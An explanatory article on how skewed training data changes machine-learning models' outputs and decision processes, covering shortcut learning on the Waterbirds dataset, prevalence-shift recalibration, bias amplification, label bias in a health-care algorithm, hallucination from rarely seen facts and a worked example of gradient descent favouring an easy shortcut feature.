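# How skewed training data changes what AI models answer and how they reach their answers

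## What a skewed dataset is and what it can change

A machine-learning model learns from a collection of examples called a training set. A training procedure uses these examples to set the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with its category, called a label. Language models learn from text in much the same way, with the next word as the label. A training set is skewed when some label, group, pairing, fact or behaviour is more or less common in it than in the setting where people will use or test the model.

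A model that saw one answer most of the time in training may simply give that answer too often. But a skew can also change the model's decision process, meaning the features it uses and the internal computation that turns them into an answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. It could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate, though it had learned little about pneumonia itself.

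### The Waterbirds images

Hospital data are messy, so researchers often study the problem on sets of pictures whose skew they control. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the best known one, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted each one onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and every other species "landbird". In the training set, they put 95% of each kind on the matching background and 5% on the other.

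That gives four groups. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists their sizes, and the other columns are calculated from those sizes.

| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy of "water behind it, so waterbird" | Accuracy of always answering "landbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 100% |
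| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 0% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 95.0% | 76.8% |

A rule that classifies birds using only the background is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds in the test set, so the same rule is right half the time there.

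The bird's appearance is a core feature, meaning that it predicts the label both in training and in use. The background rule is a shortcut, a rule based on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Which feature is core and which is misleading depends on the task. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reverses the Waterbirds task so that models have to name the background, which makes the bird the misleading feature.

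### What ordinary training rewards

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for the weights with the smallest average error over all training examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $n$ for the number of examples, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the $i$-th input and its label, and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Nothing in the formula refers to groups or features. It has an implicit weighting all the same, which appears once the Waterbirds sum is sorted by group, with $L$ for the average loss within each:

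$$0.730\,L_{\text{landbird, land}} + 0.038\,L_{\text{landbird, water}} + 0.012\,L_{\text{waterbird, land}} + 0.220\,L_{\text{waterbird, water}}$$

Any rule that works on the first and last groups gets 95% of the examples right. Training gives equal credit for every correct answer, however the model reached it.

It might seem that the remaining 5% would still push a model towards the bird. A model can remove those errors by using the bird's appearance, but a large network has another way: it can keep the background rule and memorise the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that large models fitted the rare training images perfectly and still did worst on new images of the same kind, waterbirds on land. So even a perfect training score is compatible with a shortcut plus 240 memorised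 exceptions. (Why training so often settles on the shortcut is a question about which features are easy to learn, and a later section takes it up.)

### The kinds of skew

Label skew means that some answers are much more common than others in the training data. In Waterbirds, 3,682 of the training labels are "landbird", so a model that always answered "landbird", without using the picture, would score 76.8% on the training data.

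Correlation skew means that a feature irrelevant to the task appears with one label in most training examples, as water does with waterbirds. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two sources of these correlations. Some exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend more time on water. Others come from how the data was collected. For example, if only the waterbird photographs carried a photographer's signature, the signature would predict the label only in that dataset. A model can exploit either kind, though the second should be easier to prevent.

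Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put label skew and correlation skew into one equation. They treat an input as core features $x_{\text{core}}$ plus an attribute $a$, here the background, and apply Bayes' theorem:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the bird. The second reflects correlation skew, and the third reflects label skew. Suppose the bird is too blurred to provide any evidence, so the first factor is 1 and $x_{\text{core}}$ drops out of the second. Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the training images. Water lies behind 95.0% of the waterbirds but only 25.9% of all the birds, so seeing water multiplies the estimated probability that the bird is a waterbird by about 3.7, from 23.2% to 85%. If the backgrounds had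 been evenly split for both kinds of bird, the second factor would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 23.2%. Yang and colleagues also count a shortage of one attribute as a separate shift (only 1,241 of the Waterbirds training images have a water background), and they find all three shifts in this dataset.

In frequency skew, a few facts, skills or items appear very often and most appear rarely. *Deep object detection for waterbird monitoring using aerial imagery* (2022) describes a survey with 24 classes of bird, dominated by adult terns and adult laughing gulls, and concentrates its detection work on 15 of the classes. The usual model of frequency skew is a power-law distribution, in which the item of rank $i$ appears with probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. All items are equally common when $\alpha = 0$, and the hundredth item appears a hundredth as often as the first when $\alpha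 = 1$.

A dataset has content skew when it over-represents one kind of text, behaviour or attitude, not necessarily one label. For example, a company might fine-tune a language model (train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset) on 10,000 support conversations, and in 9,000 of them the agent agrees with the customer. The model may become more agreeable than anyone intended, even though no label is wrong and no single fact dominates.

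Labels can also be skewed. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) examined the wildlife pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, and found that 12.3% were mislabeled. Many of the errors followed a pattern. For example, the class "kit fox" refers to one species, but 92% of its images show young foxes of other species, because "kit" is also the word for a young fox. A model that learns this class perfectly will label young foxes of other species as kit foxes.

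Waterbirds seems to contain a small error of the same sort. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds, although all three live on land. Each name contains the letters "tern", and terns are on the list of seabirds, so a careless text search is a plausible cause. The counts in the table above are based on the dataset's labels, so they probably include some land birds as waterbirds.

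### What a skew is not

A dataset's size doesn't determine whether it is skewed. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list limited data, imbalanced groups and sampling noise as separate sources of misleading correlations. With only twenty photographs, chance might put every waterbird on water, and several rules would fit equally well. Collecting more pictures at random fixes that, but it doesn't fix a skew in how the pictures are collected. With a hundred times as many Waterbirds images in the same proportions, the background rule would still be right for 95% of them, although a model would have 5,600 waterbirds on land to learn from instead of 56. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about web-scale data, where systematic biases remain however large the collection grows.

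Label noise is a different problem. If an annotator's mistakes have no pattern, no feature predicts them, and the many correct labels outweigh them. *Noisy Ostracods* (2024), a dataset of tiny crustaceans with naturally occurring labeling mistakes, has 5.58% noise, and a standard model trained on it had an error rate of only 4.02%. One dataset is limited evidence, but a model trained on the "kit fox" labels could not have had a lower error rate than the labels themselves, because nearly all of those errors follow the same pattern.

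A skew is a difference between two frequencies. Whether it does harm depends on what the model learns from it and what people use the model for. Some deliberate skews help, and later sections explain when.

### Did the outputs move, and did the decision process change?

Skewed data can change a model's answers or how it reaches them, and either change can happen without the other. For example, a model that uses only the bird's appearance but has learned from mostly landbirds will tend to answer "landbird" when a photograph is blurred. Its answers have changed, but it still uses the right features. A model that has switched from using the bird to using the background has completely changed its decision process, but on images like the training images it gives the same answer as before 95% of the time. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, make a similar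 distinction between the "What" of a problem, the task a model solves, and the "How", the cues it bases its answers on.

Average accuracy, the share of all test examples that a model gets right, is a poor guide to both. As a measure of outputs it drowns the small groups: on data with the Waterbirds training proportions, a model could fail on every single waterbird on land and lose 1.2 points. The usual remedy is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and irrelevant feature the model handles worst:

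$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \text{Acc}_g$$

Sagawa and colleagues measured both on Waterbirds with one standard image network. They always minimised the plain average loss and changed only how strongly they trained the network to fit the training data.

| Ordinary training on Waterbirds | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings, to convergence | 97.3% | 60.0% |
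| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped after one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |

Average accuracy drops by 3.5 points from top to bottom, and accuracy on the worst group drops by more than 53. The averages are so high because they weight the groups as the training set does. Roder and Schweighofer, who count every test image equally, got 93.6% on average and 74.9% on the worst group with ordinary training. When they removed the 240 exceptions from the training set, accuracy on the worst group fell to 33.4%.

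Average accuracy is an even weaker guide to how a model decides, because different rules can earn the same score. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always in two of the corners and the moons in the other two. The network sorted new pictures of the same kind very well, but guessed at random once the shapes moved to other corners. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would all have passed the first test. Passing that test also separates a shortcut from ordinary overfitting, where a rule fits the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source.

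A model that has learned a worse rule can even score higher on an ordinary test. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a numerical problem. Both algorithms depend only on the rank order of the problem's values, so the researchers could stretch the values without changing the right prediction. A model with all the features scored an $R^2$ (the share of variation it explains) of 0.85 on the original problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both, so a test on the original problems alone would have favoured the first model.

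Worst-group accuracy is much better evidence of a shortcut, but it still measures only outputs. A group can score badly because it is rare, because its pictures are harder, or because its labels are wrong. Qwen3-VL, a large general-purpose model that Roder and Schweighofer tested without any Waterbirds training, scored 86.5% on average and 70.6% on the worst group, despite instructions to ignore the background. The background may have influenced it anyway, and it may also have lost marks for correctly classifying a few mislabelled towhees.

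Researchers can study the decision process more directly by examining a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations to test what information the activations contain. If a probe can tell land from water, the network has encoded the background, but its answer may not depend on it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, models trained on the skewed images could predict from the core feature when the misleading feature was absent, but they did poorly when the two conflicted because they relied too little on the core feature.

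Changing a model's internals and measuring the effect on its answers gives stronger evidence. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) identified the ten internal components in each of several image models that were most associated with location but not with birds, and replaced their activity with its average value. Worst-group accuracy on a rebuilt version of Waterbirds rose significantly for every model, so those components had been making the answers depend on the background.

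Waterbirds is an easy case. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) criticizes the standard benchmarks for having only two classes and a misleading feature that models pick up very early in training. In most real datasets, nobody has a list of the groups, and the first difficulty is guessing which feature is misleading, as the background is in Waterbirds.

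## Predicting how a skew will move the outputs

Label skew is the one kind of skew whose effect on the outputs follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model reports the probability that a patient is sick, and the clinic differs from the training data only in how many patients are sick. Bayes' theorem is easiest to use here with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

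$$\frac{P(\text{sick} \mid x)}{P(\text{healthy} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{sick})}{P(x \mid \text{healthy})} \cdot \frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}$$

Here $x$ is the patient's scan and $\pi_0$ is the share of sick patients in the training data. The middle fraction is the evidence in the scan, and it stays the same however common the disease is. If the share in the clinic is $\pi$, the training odds have to come out and the clinic's odds have to go in:

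$$\text{real odds} = \text{model's odds} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

If a model is trained on scans from a group in which 50% of patients are sick, its outputs need correcting in a clinic where 1% are sick. An output of 0.90 for a scan means odds of 9. The odds of sickness were 1 in the training data and are 1/99 in the clinic, so the corrected odds are 9/99, or a probability of about 0.083. Counting patients gives the same answer. Among 10,000 patients at the clinic, 100 are sick and 9,900 are healthy. If 9% of the sick and 1% of the healthy have a scan like this one, that is 9 sick patients and 99 healthy ones, and 9 out of 108 is 8.3%. In this clinic, a patient is more likely to be sick than healthy only if the model's output is above 0.99.

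Developers deliberately train many medical scores on data in which the classes are more balanced than they will be in the clinic, as Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*.

With more than two classes, the user multiplies each class's probability by its real share divided by its training share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The clinic's share can come from medical records or published disease rates. The user can also estimate it from the model's outputs on unlabelled cases by correcting them with a guessed share, averaging the corrected outputs to get a better guess, and repeating until the guess stops changing.

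### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that sick patients look the same in both places, and that healthy ones do too. This assumption fails if the new clinic uses a different scanner or sees the disease at an earlier stage. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, shows that knowing the new share of positives isn't enough, because many different adjustments would match it. The right one depends on what else changed. For example, suppose the share of sick patients falls because the clinic now sees younger people. If the model already takes age into account and the risk at each age hasn't changed, the outputs are already right and the correction would make them wrong.

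Tasche also gives a partial check on whether only the class shares have changed. The correction never changes the order in which a model ranks patients, so under pure label skew the AUC (the chance that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one) should be the same in both places. If it differs by more than sampling error, something else has changed too.

The formula also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that among cases like those in the training data, 90% of those it scores at 0.90 are sick. If the model is miscalibrated, the corrected probability will be wrong too. If 80% of those cases were actually sick, the corrected probability should be 3.9%, and if 99% were, it should be 50%.

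Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested networks on 30 medical image tasks, using samples in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew as class frequencies in deployment moved further from those in development. The most popular fix, dividing all of a network's raw scores by one number, did not solve this. Adding a constant for each class and weighting the fit by the class shares expected in deployment kept the error close to zero and cut the expected loss from wrong decisions by 25% on average. Of 53 papers that had used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

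General-purpose models raise a further difficulty, since they have no known training share for a new task. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, describe a bank that sends a message to a human when its routing model is less than 90% confident. Normally one message in ten is a complaint, and after an outage it is four in ten. (By the odds formula, a message that scored 0.30 for "complaint" should now count as 0.72.)

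They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over the options a user supplies, and used its average prediction in place of the missing training share. This lowered calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, the two datasets where Jev was initially worst calibrated. The effect on the other three datasets was not significant. Recalibrating on labelled examples helped far more, so even a small labelled sample from the new setting is probably worth collecting.

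### Outputs more lopsided than the data

A model's answers can be more lopsided than its training data, which researchers call bias amplification. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured it in a system that describes who is doing what in a picture. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but in 16% of the system's descriptions. Across all activities, the majority gender's share was on average 5.0 percentage points higher in the predictions than in the training data. For objects in a second dataset, it was 3.6 points higher.

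Much of this can happen without any fault in the model. If a picture gives no clue about the cook and two thirds of cooks are women, the most accurate single answer is "woman" every time, so a 67% majority in the data becomes 100% in the answers. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derived the size of the effect for the best possible classifier on two bell-shaped classes. Let $p$ be the share of the majority class and $D$ the distance between the class averages, in units of the spread within each class. The share of majority answers exceeds $p$ by

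$$B = (1-p) - (1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta + \tfrac{D}{2}\right) - p\,\Phi\!\left(\beta - \tfrac{D}{2}\right), \qquad \beta = -\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies the formula to a majority of 75%.

| Distance between classes ($D$) | Majority answers | Minority cases found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 2.6% | 75.1% |
| 1 | 89.0% | 27% | 77.7% |
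| 2 | 78.6% | 67% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 75.9% | 87% | 94.5% |

The weaker the evidence, the more often the model gives the majority answer. Real data roughly fit this pattern. On a drug-use dataset with a 78% majority and a distance of 0.86, a simple classifier gave the majority answer about 12 percentage points too often. Any change that removes this kind of amplification lowers accuracy. However, the amplification comes from forcing the model to give a single answer. A calibrated model that reports probabilities will still average 75% for the majority, even in the top row, so the simplest remedy may be to keep the probabilities.

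Leino and colleagues also found an avoidable kind. When training data are scarce, ordinary training tends to give too much weight to many weakly informative features. If most of these features point towards one class, the model over-predicts that class, even where the two classes are equally common. This over-prediction shrinks as the training set grows.

The choice of measure matters. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) points out that a widely used photo collection, COCO, contains about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of its pictures of ovens, so the 2017 measure treats ovens as a male object. In fact ovens appear with men less often than chance would predict. A model trained on these pictures linked ovens with women even more strongly, and the older measure scored this as a reduction in bias. The newer measure starts from each group's own rate:

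$$\Delta_{at} = P(\text{model answers } t \mid \text{group } a) - P(\text{label is } t \mid \text{group } a)$$

It then counts the difference as amplification only if the difference is in the same direction as the existing association. It also separates errors about the object from errors about the person. A score of zero means the model is exactly as skewed as its data, which may still be unacceptable.

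A group's rate of positive answers equals its true rate plus its false positives minus its false negatives, so amplification between two groups comes from a difference in their balance of these errors. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) uses this to explain automated scoring of work by English language learners. A model amplifies the existing gap if it more often gives other students high scores they don't deserve and more often fails to give learners the high scores they do deserve.

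In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) investigated when networks amplify a bias in their training data. They sorted small pictures into two arbitrary classes and inverted the colours of more pictures in one class than in the other. Networks amplified the association between class and inversion at every intermediate strength, and usually amplified it more as it grew stronger. Amplification was largest early in training, because inverted colours are easier to recognise than objects. When the researchers instead made inversion the label and the object the group, networks weakened the association early in training. Very small and very large networks amplified more than those in between.

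A related quantity is the gap in error between groups. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares this gap when the groups share one model with the gap when each group has its own. In the paper's linear models, sharing can widen the gap even when the groups are equal in size and the data contain no misleading feature. The risk is greatest when the model has more parameters than examples and the data have about as many features as examples. Sharing can also narrow the gap. It did so in an experiment with coloured digits, in which the researchers flipped 25% of the labels on green digits and 5% on red ones, probably because the cleaner red labels also taught the shared network to read green digits. The theory assumes roughly normal data and simple models, so it is more useful for identifying risky set-ups than for predicting the size of the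 gap in a real network.

### Varying the ratio of women to men

When a group is rare but has the same mix of labels as everyone else, the odds formula predicts no shift, and any effect has to come from how well the model recognises the rare group's cases. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*. They used 35,884 images of skin lesions to build training sets of equal size that were 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% or 100% female. Each set had equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions for every sex it included. The test set was half female.

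They repeated each mix with five random splits and three training methods, for a total of 105 runs. The methods were ordinary training, training that also made the network predict the patient's sex, and training that penalised the network for encoding sex. Overall scores stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 in all runs.

The scores for each sex changed more, and not symmetrically. With male-majority training data, all three methods did better on men. With 75% or 95% women, ordinary training did about equally well on both sexes. Only an all-female training set gave women an advantage, and it was smaller than the advantage men had with an all-male set. A forecast based on the ratio alone would have been wrong for half of the range. The researchers suggest that the networks overfit to male-specific cues such as body hair, but they did not test this.

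The pattern for age was different again. Scores were highest for patients aged 50 or under and tended to fall with age, whether the training data came mostly from young patients, mostly from old patients or from a balanced mix. Older skin may be harder to read, in which case balancing the data can't close the gap.

The study used only five runs per setting, and the researchers deliberately ran no significance tests. They also cite earlier work that showed no significant difference between the sexes in a commercial classifier trained on over 150,000 mostly male images, perhaps because a dataset that large still contained enough women.

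### When the label measures the wrong thing

All of these calculations treat the label as the truth. The best-known case where it wasn't is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The developer had trained it to predict each patient's future health-care costs, as a substitute for health needs. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care.

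The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Yet at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Treating equally sick patients equally would have raised the share of enrolled patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this measurement bias and explains that ordinary validation misses it because the test only checks whether the model predicts the substitute correctly. Fairness corrections can fail for the same reason. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates loan records in which clerks treat late repayments by men and women differently, and finds that fairness rules based on those records fail.

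Leaving out the group variable doesn't solve the problem either. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) works out how much label bias a model inherits. Suppose reviewers score men $b$ points too high and women $b$ points too low. The bias adds

$$2b \times \left(\text{average } P(\text{man} \mid \text{male version}) - \text{average } P(\text{man} \mid \text{female version})\right)$$

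to the gap between a male-presenting and a female-presenting version of the same application, where $P(\text{man})$ is the probability that the inputs imply. If $b$ is 3 and the two averages differ by 0.4, the model inherits 2.4 of the 6 points. It inherits nothing only if the inputs give no hint of the applicant's sex.

Changing the label did help with the health-care algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data and found that Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the developer on a label that combined cost and health, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule requiring health providers and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce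 discrimination by such tools. Finding this kind of bias still requires someone to check what the label measures.

### Facts that appear once

A similar forecast is possible for language models, even though they don't choose from a short list of labels. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of ordinary people. On these facts, a model fresh from pretraining will give false answers at a rate of at least about the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

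The reason goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If a random statement is deleted from the training data, its fact disappears only if it appeared once. So the share of statements whose fact appears only once estimates the chance that the next question will concern a fact the data never contained. A model that answers such a question with a date will almost always be wrong.

This floor depends on how often people ask about each fact. If a million statements are drawn from a million equally common facts, about 37% of the statements concern a fact that appears only once. If the facts follow a power law with $\alpha = 1$, only about 15% do, because popular facts are repeated. But the proof assumes that questions cover facts in the same proportions as the training data. If users ask about every fact equally often, about 37% of their questions concern a fact missing from the even dataset, compared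 with about 78% for the skewed one. Frequency skew therefore improves average performance on popular questions but makes performance on the rest much worse.

The result also assumes that the model is calibrated to its training text and gives an answer. A model that says "I don't know", or looks the fact up, can go below the floor, so the floor is a good forecast for a raw pretrained model but a weaker one for a finished product. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after later training because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance.

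### Ratings that favour familiar text

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on people's ratings of its answers, and a small skew in those ratings can remove much of its variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability, in other words if it was more typical text. Suppose this adds $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the rating of answer $y$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference (not the power-law exponent). The usual training method maximises the rating, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model. Its best solution is

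$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the answer's real quality. When several answers are equally good, the last factor cancels, and what remains is the original distribution raised to a power above 1.

For example, suppose a model tells five equally good jokes with probabilities of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10%, and $\alpha/\beta$ is 2. Cubing and rescaling gives 75%, 18%, 4%, 1% and 1%. No rater disliked the rare jokes, yet they have almost disappeared. The effect should be strongest in creative writing and open-ended questions, where many answers are about equally good, and weakest where one answer is clearly best. (A later section covers ways to correct for this.)

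### The order for a new dataset

The order matters because an early mistake spoils the later calculations.

1. Ask what the label records. If it is a substitute, such as cost for need, check a sample from each group against the real target before calculating anything else.
2. Compare the class shares with those in the place of use. If each class will look the same there, apply the odds formula, and check calibration on a few labelled local cases.
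3. Find out whether the system will report probabilities or single answers. For single answers, expect too many majority answers wherever the evidence is weak.
4. Count the examples in each group, and the labels within each group. If the label rates differ, expect the model to reproduce the difference and perhaps enlarge it. If only the numbers differ, the small group may do worse, but the skin-lesion results make even the direction uncertain.
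5. For a language model, estimate how many of the relevant facts appear once and how often users will ask about rare ones. Then check whether raters preferred typical answers among equally good ones.

The forecasts become less exact further down the list. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that the field has no theory that predicts a model's behaviour from the characteristics of its data, so work on fairness still proceeds by trial and error. From the fourth step on, the forecasts mainly help in deciding which groups and questions to test first.

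## Predicting which rule a model will learn, and what changes inside it

In Waterbirds, the bird predicts the label better than the background does, yet networks rely heavily on the background. Group and label counts can't explain this. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains it with two quantities. Predictivity is how often a feature points to the right label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the raw input. A network can rely on a less predictive feature over a more predictive one if the less predictive feature is available enough.

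### Setting reliability and ease separately

A feature's reliability and its ease of extraction are mixed together in ordinary photographs, so Hermann and colleagues generated data in which they could set each one separately. Every example starts as two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut, each drawn from a bell curve centred above zero for one class and below zero for the other. Moving the centres apart makes a feature more reliable. The researchers then multiplied each number by a scale factor and spread it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input. A larger factor makes a feature easier to extract but adds no information about the label.

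The core feature was right 90% of the time. The shortcut was right at most that often, and its scale factor was at least as large. After training on 3,200 examples, each network classified 900 points on a grid covering all combinations of the two features. Its reliance on the shortcut was

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

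where $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's answer (0 or 1) at grid point $i$, and $z_s$ and $z_c$ are the shortcut and the core feature. A network that used only the shortcut would score 1, and one that used only the core feature would score −1. Even the best possible classifier makes some use of the shortcut here, because the two features are correlated. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtracted its reliance from the network's and called the difference shortcut bias.

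When the features were equally reliable, networks relied more on the one with the larger scale factor. If the shortcut's scale factor was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less reliable. For example, a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the core feature's scale produced a clear bias, which was larger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units, such as ReLUs (which output zero when their input is negative), was enough to produce it.

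The researchers also derived the trade-off for a very wide two-layer ReLU network. Let $a$ be a feature's scale factor and $\mu$ the distance of its class centres from zero. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$. A reliability of 90% corresponds to $\mu = 1.28$, 85% to 1.04 and 60% to 0.25. By this formula, the network becomes more sensitive to an 85% shortcut than to a 90% core feature once the shortcut's scale is 1.24 times the core feature's. A 60% shortcut needs about 5 times the scale. These thresholds are rough because the derivation relies on several approximations and predicts only which feature the network is more sensitive to.

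Tests with images gave similar results. In one test, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape encoded one of the two features. When the circle was four times as large as the square, a standard image network relied more on the circle's colour even when the square's colour was more reliable. This may be why backgrounds are such common shortcuts, since they usually fill more of an image than the object does.

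Hermann and colleagues then returned to Waterbirds photographs and varied how reliably the background predicted the label. As it became more reliable, accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background matched and fell where they conflicted, by far more than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing its colour weakened the effect. These changes made the background harder to use without making it less reliable, so they are the best evidence that ease of use matters separately from reliability in real images.

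### Two features, worked by hand

A model with two weights shows how an easier feature gains an advantage in training. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature has size 1 and is always right, so $x_c = y$. The shortcut has size 3 and is right in 95% of examples, where $x_s = 3y$. In the rest, $x_s = -3y$. The model computes a score, $w_c x_c + w_s x_s$, and answers with its sign. Training minimises the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the score multiplied by $y$, which is positive when the answer is right.

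Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. Each example pushes a weight by $y$ times the feature, multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

which is the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. When both weights are zero, this is one half for every example. The average push on each weight is then

$$w_c:\ \tfrac12 \times 1 \qquad\qquad w_s:\ \tfrac12 \times (0.95 \times 3 - 0.05 \times 3) = \tfrac12 \times 2.7$$

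The first step therefore moves the shortcut's weight 2.7 times as far as the other feature's weight. The shortcut's value is also three times as large, so it contributes 8.1 times as much to the score. When the two features disagree, the margin is proportional to $1 - 8.1$, which is negative, so the model gets every such example wrong.

More generally, a shortcut of size $a$ and reliability $p$ contributes $a^2(2p-1)$ times as much as the core feature. Size is squared because it affects both the push and the score, while reliability counts only once. At size 3, a shortcut that was right 56% of the time would still outweigh the core feature after the first step.

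The table follows the same model through further steps, with a step size of 0.1.

| Steps | Core contribution | Shortcut contribution | Answer when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.41 | wrong |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.8 | wrong |
| 50 | 0.7 | 2.4 | wrong |
| 200 | 1.7 | 1.9 | wrong |
| 250 | 1.9 | 1.8 | right |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 1.5 | right |

This model does recover. The shortcut's contribution peaks after about 50 steps, and the core feature's overtakes it after about 230. But the shortcut never disappears. Its contribution settles at $\tfrac12 \ln 19$, or about 1.47, while the core feature's grows only with the logarithm of training time. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved that the shortcut's relative contribution shrinks this slowly in a wider class of linear models. The ratio of the shortcut's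 contribution to the core feature's falls like $1/\ln t$ with training time $t$, and it falls more slowly when the shortcut is more reliable.

Networks trained on Waterbirds get nearly every training picture right but still fail on many new pictures of waterbirds on land. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why these networks don't recover in the same way.

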